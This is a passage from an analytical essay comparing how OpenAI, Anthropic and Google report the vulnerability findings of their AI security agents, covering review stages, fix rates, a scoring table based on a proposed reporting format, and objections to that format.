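OpenAI publishes less about Codex Security (formerly Aardvark), an agent that searches customers' code for vulnerabilities. *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that in 30 days the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits (sets of code changes) and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. It doesn't say how many of these a person had reviewed.

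OpenAI argues that the agent produces little noise because critical issues appeared in under 0.1 percent of commits. But that percentage only measures how often the agent flagged a critical issue, and it would be the same if all 792 flags were wrong. The company also reports that false-positive rates fell by more than 50 percent, but it doesn't give the starting rate. The fall could have been from 80 percent to 39 or from 4 percent to under 2.

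In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported that people had marked more than 70,000 Codex Security findings as fixed, and that over 500,000 had "automatically been determined to be fixed". That sentence identifies who or what assessed the fixes, as the format requires. The graphic below it shows only the larger number, labeled "500K+ Fixed findings". OpenAI doesn't explain how the automatic check works. It also doesn't give the total number of findings, so readers can't calculate a fix rate.

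Patch the Planet, the open-source part of OpenAI's Daybreak security programme, pairs the company's models with security engineers from Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) states that the engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before sending it to a maintainer, a stricter policy than Anthropic's. It also warns that OpenAI's models "produce a high volume of false positives", but doesn't give the number of candidates that the engineers rejected. The programme's precision could therefore be poor before the engineers' review and excellent after it.

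Both partners publish running totals, neither with a date:

| | OpenAI's *Daybreak* page | Trail of Bits tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Codebases | 65 | 72 |
| Issues | 1,885 "surfaced for validation" | 2,055 "reported" |
| Awaiting a patch | No figure | 1,376 |
| Patches written | 661 | 679 |
| Patches awaiting acceptance | No figure | 207 |
| Patches accepted | 458 | 472 |

The Trail of Bits figures add up at every step (1,376 + 679 = 2,055, and 207 + 472 = 679). OpenAI's figures are all slightly lower, so they may be older. But the labels conflict. OpenAI's "surfaced for validation" suggests that nobody has checked the issues yet, while the tracker lists those awaiting a patch as "reported + confirmed". If the two pages count the same things, OpenAI's label understates how far the issues have been verified.

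It is also unclear what counts as an issue. After the first week, Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs but only 51 "issues filed", apparently meaning entries in the projects' public trackers. On the later page, every bug found seems to count as an issue. Not all of these issues are vulnerabilities, since curl was treating only one of its 22 as a confirmed vulnerability in June. The 23 percent of issues with an accepted patch (472 of 2,055) is therefore not comparable with Anthropic's patch rate of 12.4 percent. The engineers in Patch the Planet also write patches themselves, which makes a higher rate likely.

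OpenAI's announcements vary just as much. In June it reported that models had flagged hundreds of potential issues in the Linux kernel, and that 24 working privilege-escalation attacks (which give an ordinary user more control over a machine) covered only some of them. It also reported that its researchers had confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in the operating system FreeBSD. Two months later, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) claimed "over 400 vulnerabilities" in an unnamed kernel without saying whether anyone had confirmed them.

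Google's reports on Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, start at a later stage. Google's *A summer of security* directs readers to an issue tracker with all the publicly disclosed vulnerabilities the agent has found. When Google announced 20 vulnerabilities in August 2025, iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reported that each had a priority and an impact level, but that details would stay private until maintainers fixed the flaws. A list of disclosed flaws is easy to check one by one, but it leaves out candidates that people rejected.

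The Chrome team's July post mentions Big Sleep but gives no separate total for it. The nearest figure is for May, when Big Sleep and another tool, CodeMender, helped block more than 20 vulnerabilities before they reached users. The post also doesn't break down its main number, 1,072 security bugs fixed in two Chrome releases, by who or what found them.

The next table scores each lab on the eight columns, with one point for "yes" and half a point for "partly":

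| Column | Anthropic's dashboard | OpenAI on Codex Security | OpenAI on Daybreak | Google on Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Unit | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Source stage | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Assessor | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Selection rule | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Excluded, with reasons | Partly | No | No | No |
| Pending | Partly | No | No | Partly |
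| Date | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total out of 8 | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

Counting the Trail of Bits tracker would raise Daybreak's score to 3.5. The order of the lower three depends on a few debatable half points, but Anthropic's lead doesn't. Anthropic leads partly because several of the columns come from its own dashboard. A format based on individual public records would favour Google, which documents every security bug that reaches Chrome's main release.

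### Existing standards for AI reports

STREAM overlaps with this format. Its first version is for benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) about chemical and biological weapons. It recommends that developers report the number of questions, the exact model version, who graded the answers, and how often human graders agreed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares STREAM with three reports that AI developers published before it existed, partly to learn which of its recommendations are hard to follow.

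STREAM's questions about graders would work well for the firms that review Claude's findings. But every answer in a benchmark normally gets a grade, so STREAM has no entry for unchecked items, how the developer chose which items to check, or what happened to the checked items afterwards.

McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM to cybersecurity would be fairly easy. That is plausible for benchmarks such as CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities (OpenAI reports 85.6 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber). A report on an open-ended search for unknown flaws would need the additional columns for source stage, selection, exclusions and pending items. Like STREAM, the other proposals they review cover evaluations of models and not what later happens to a model's findings. One example is "Audit Cards", which record who evaluated a model and with what resources.

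STREAM's other limit is that it assesses how well a developer reports an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. The proposed table has the same limit, because a lab could fill in all eight columns and still have careless reviewers.

### Objections

A lab can publish totals while keeping individual flaws secret until maintainers have fixed them. Totals across hundreds of projects give attackers very little, and Anthropic already publishes them. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would go further by naming the vendor and product within about a week of reporting each flaw, without technical details, and that Big Sleep would do the same. He argued that the mere existence of a bug is "neither surprising nor alarming".

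His argument was about a "small set of issues" and may not hold for thousands. If a lab announced that a volunteer project had 60 unfixed reports, attackers with their own AI tools would know where to search. Labs should therefore publish totals rather than a row for each project. OpenAI had a similar reason not to name the kernel with 400 flaws, but it could safely have said how many of those flaws people had confirmed.

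Publishing totals doesn't answer Schneier's complaint that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'", because outsiders can't check the verdicts behind the totals. The best available reply is STREAM's recommendation that developers give sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that party's statement. The security firms have seen many of the details, but Anthropic pays them. Even with an independent statement, the public would have to trust the institute until the flaws became public, so this part of the objection has no complete answer.

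The time needed for review is a weaker objection to the table. Google's Chrome team used to take from 5 to more than 30 minutes to triage one security report. At that pace, the 28,365 candidates that Anthropic had neither reviewed nor reported by November would take roughly 2,400 to 14,200 hours. The real total is probably higher, since Chrome's developers know their own code and Anthropic's firms also have to write reports. A random audit of 770 findings would take 64 to 385 hours at the same pace.

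But filling in the table requires no extra review, since a lab that has checked nothing can enter all its candidates as pending. Some entries would take staff time, such as sorting 3,635 maintainers' replies by outcome, but most are counts that a lab should already have in its database. The work of reviewing findings is a good reason to leave them unreviewed, but the lab should still report how many there are.

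The objection that the format penalises the most open lab is harder to answer. In September, VulnCheck could calculate that only 0.8 percent of Anthropic's findings (202 of 26,153) had been fixed, because Anthropic had published the total. Nobody can calculate that rate for Codex Security. A reader who compares "0.8 percent" with "500K+ Fixed findings" will think worse of the company that disclosed more.

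Openness does help labs correct their records. In June, VulnCheck noticed that CVE-2026-4747, the only CVE in Anthropic's first Glasswing report, was missing from the ledger, and the November dashboard lists it. But better records may not make up for months of bad headlines.

The penalty would shrink if every lab published the same table and readers treated a missing row as a bad sign. Medical journals can ask for a CONSORT diagram because researchers need journals to publish their trials. AI labs publish on their own websites, where no editor can send back an incomplete table. Unless regulators, large customers or an agreement among the labs create similar pressure, a lab that adopts the format alone will probably be penalized.

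Finally, journalists may drop the qualifiers anyway. OpenAI reported 792 critical "findings", which SecurityWeek described as nearly 800 critical vulnerabilities. Paganini (2026), in *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*, wrote that Google said AI had found all 1,072 Chrome bugs. Google had not said that, and its total probably includes bugs from outside researchers, who sent Chrome more reports in the first months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

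A lab can reduce the damage if its title, first sentence and graphics use a number that stays true when somebody shortens the description. "1,094 confirmed severe vulnerabilities" stays true if a journalist cuts "confirmed", but "6,202 severe candidates" becomes false if "candidates" turns into "vulnerabilities". OpenAI could have used its graphic to show the 70,000 fixes that people had marked. Google could have published how many of the 1,072 bugs its AI tools found.

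This doesn't help a lab whose only number is unreviewed, as with the 792. The lab could keep that number out of the headline until people have checked a sample, but a less careful competitor might get the publicity in the meantime.
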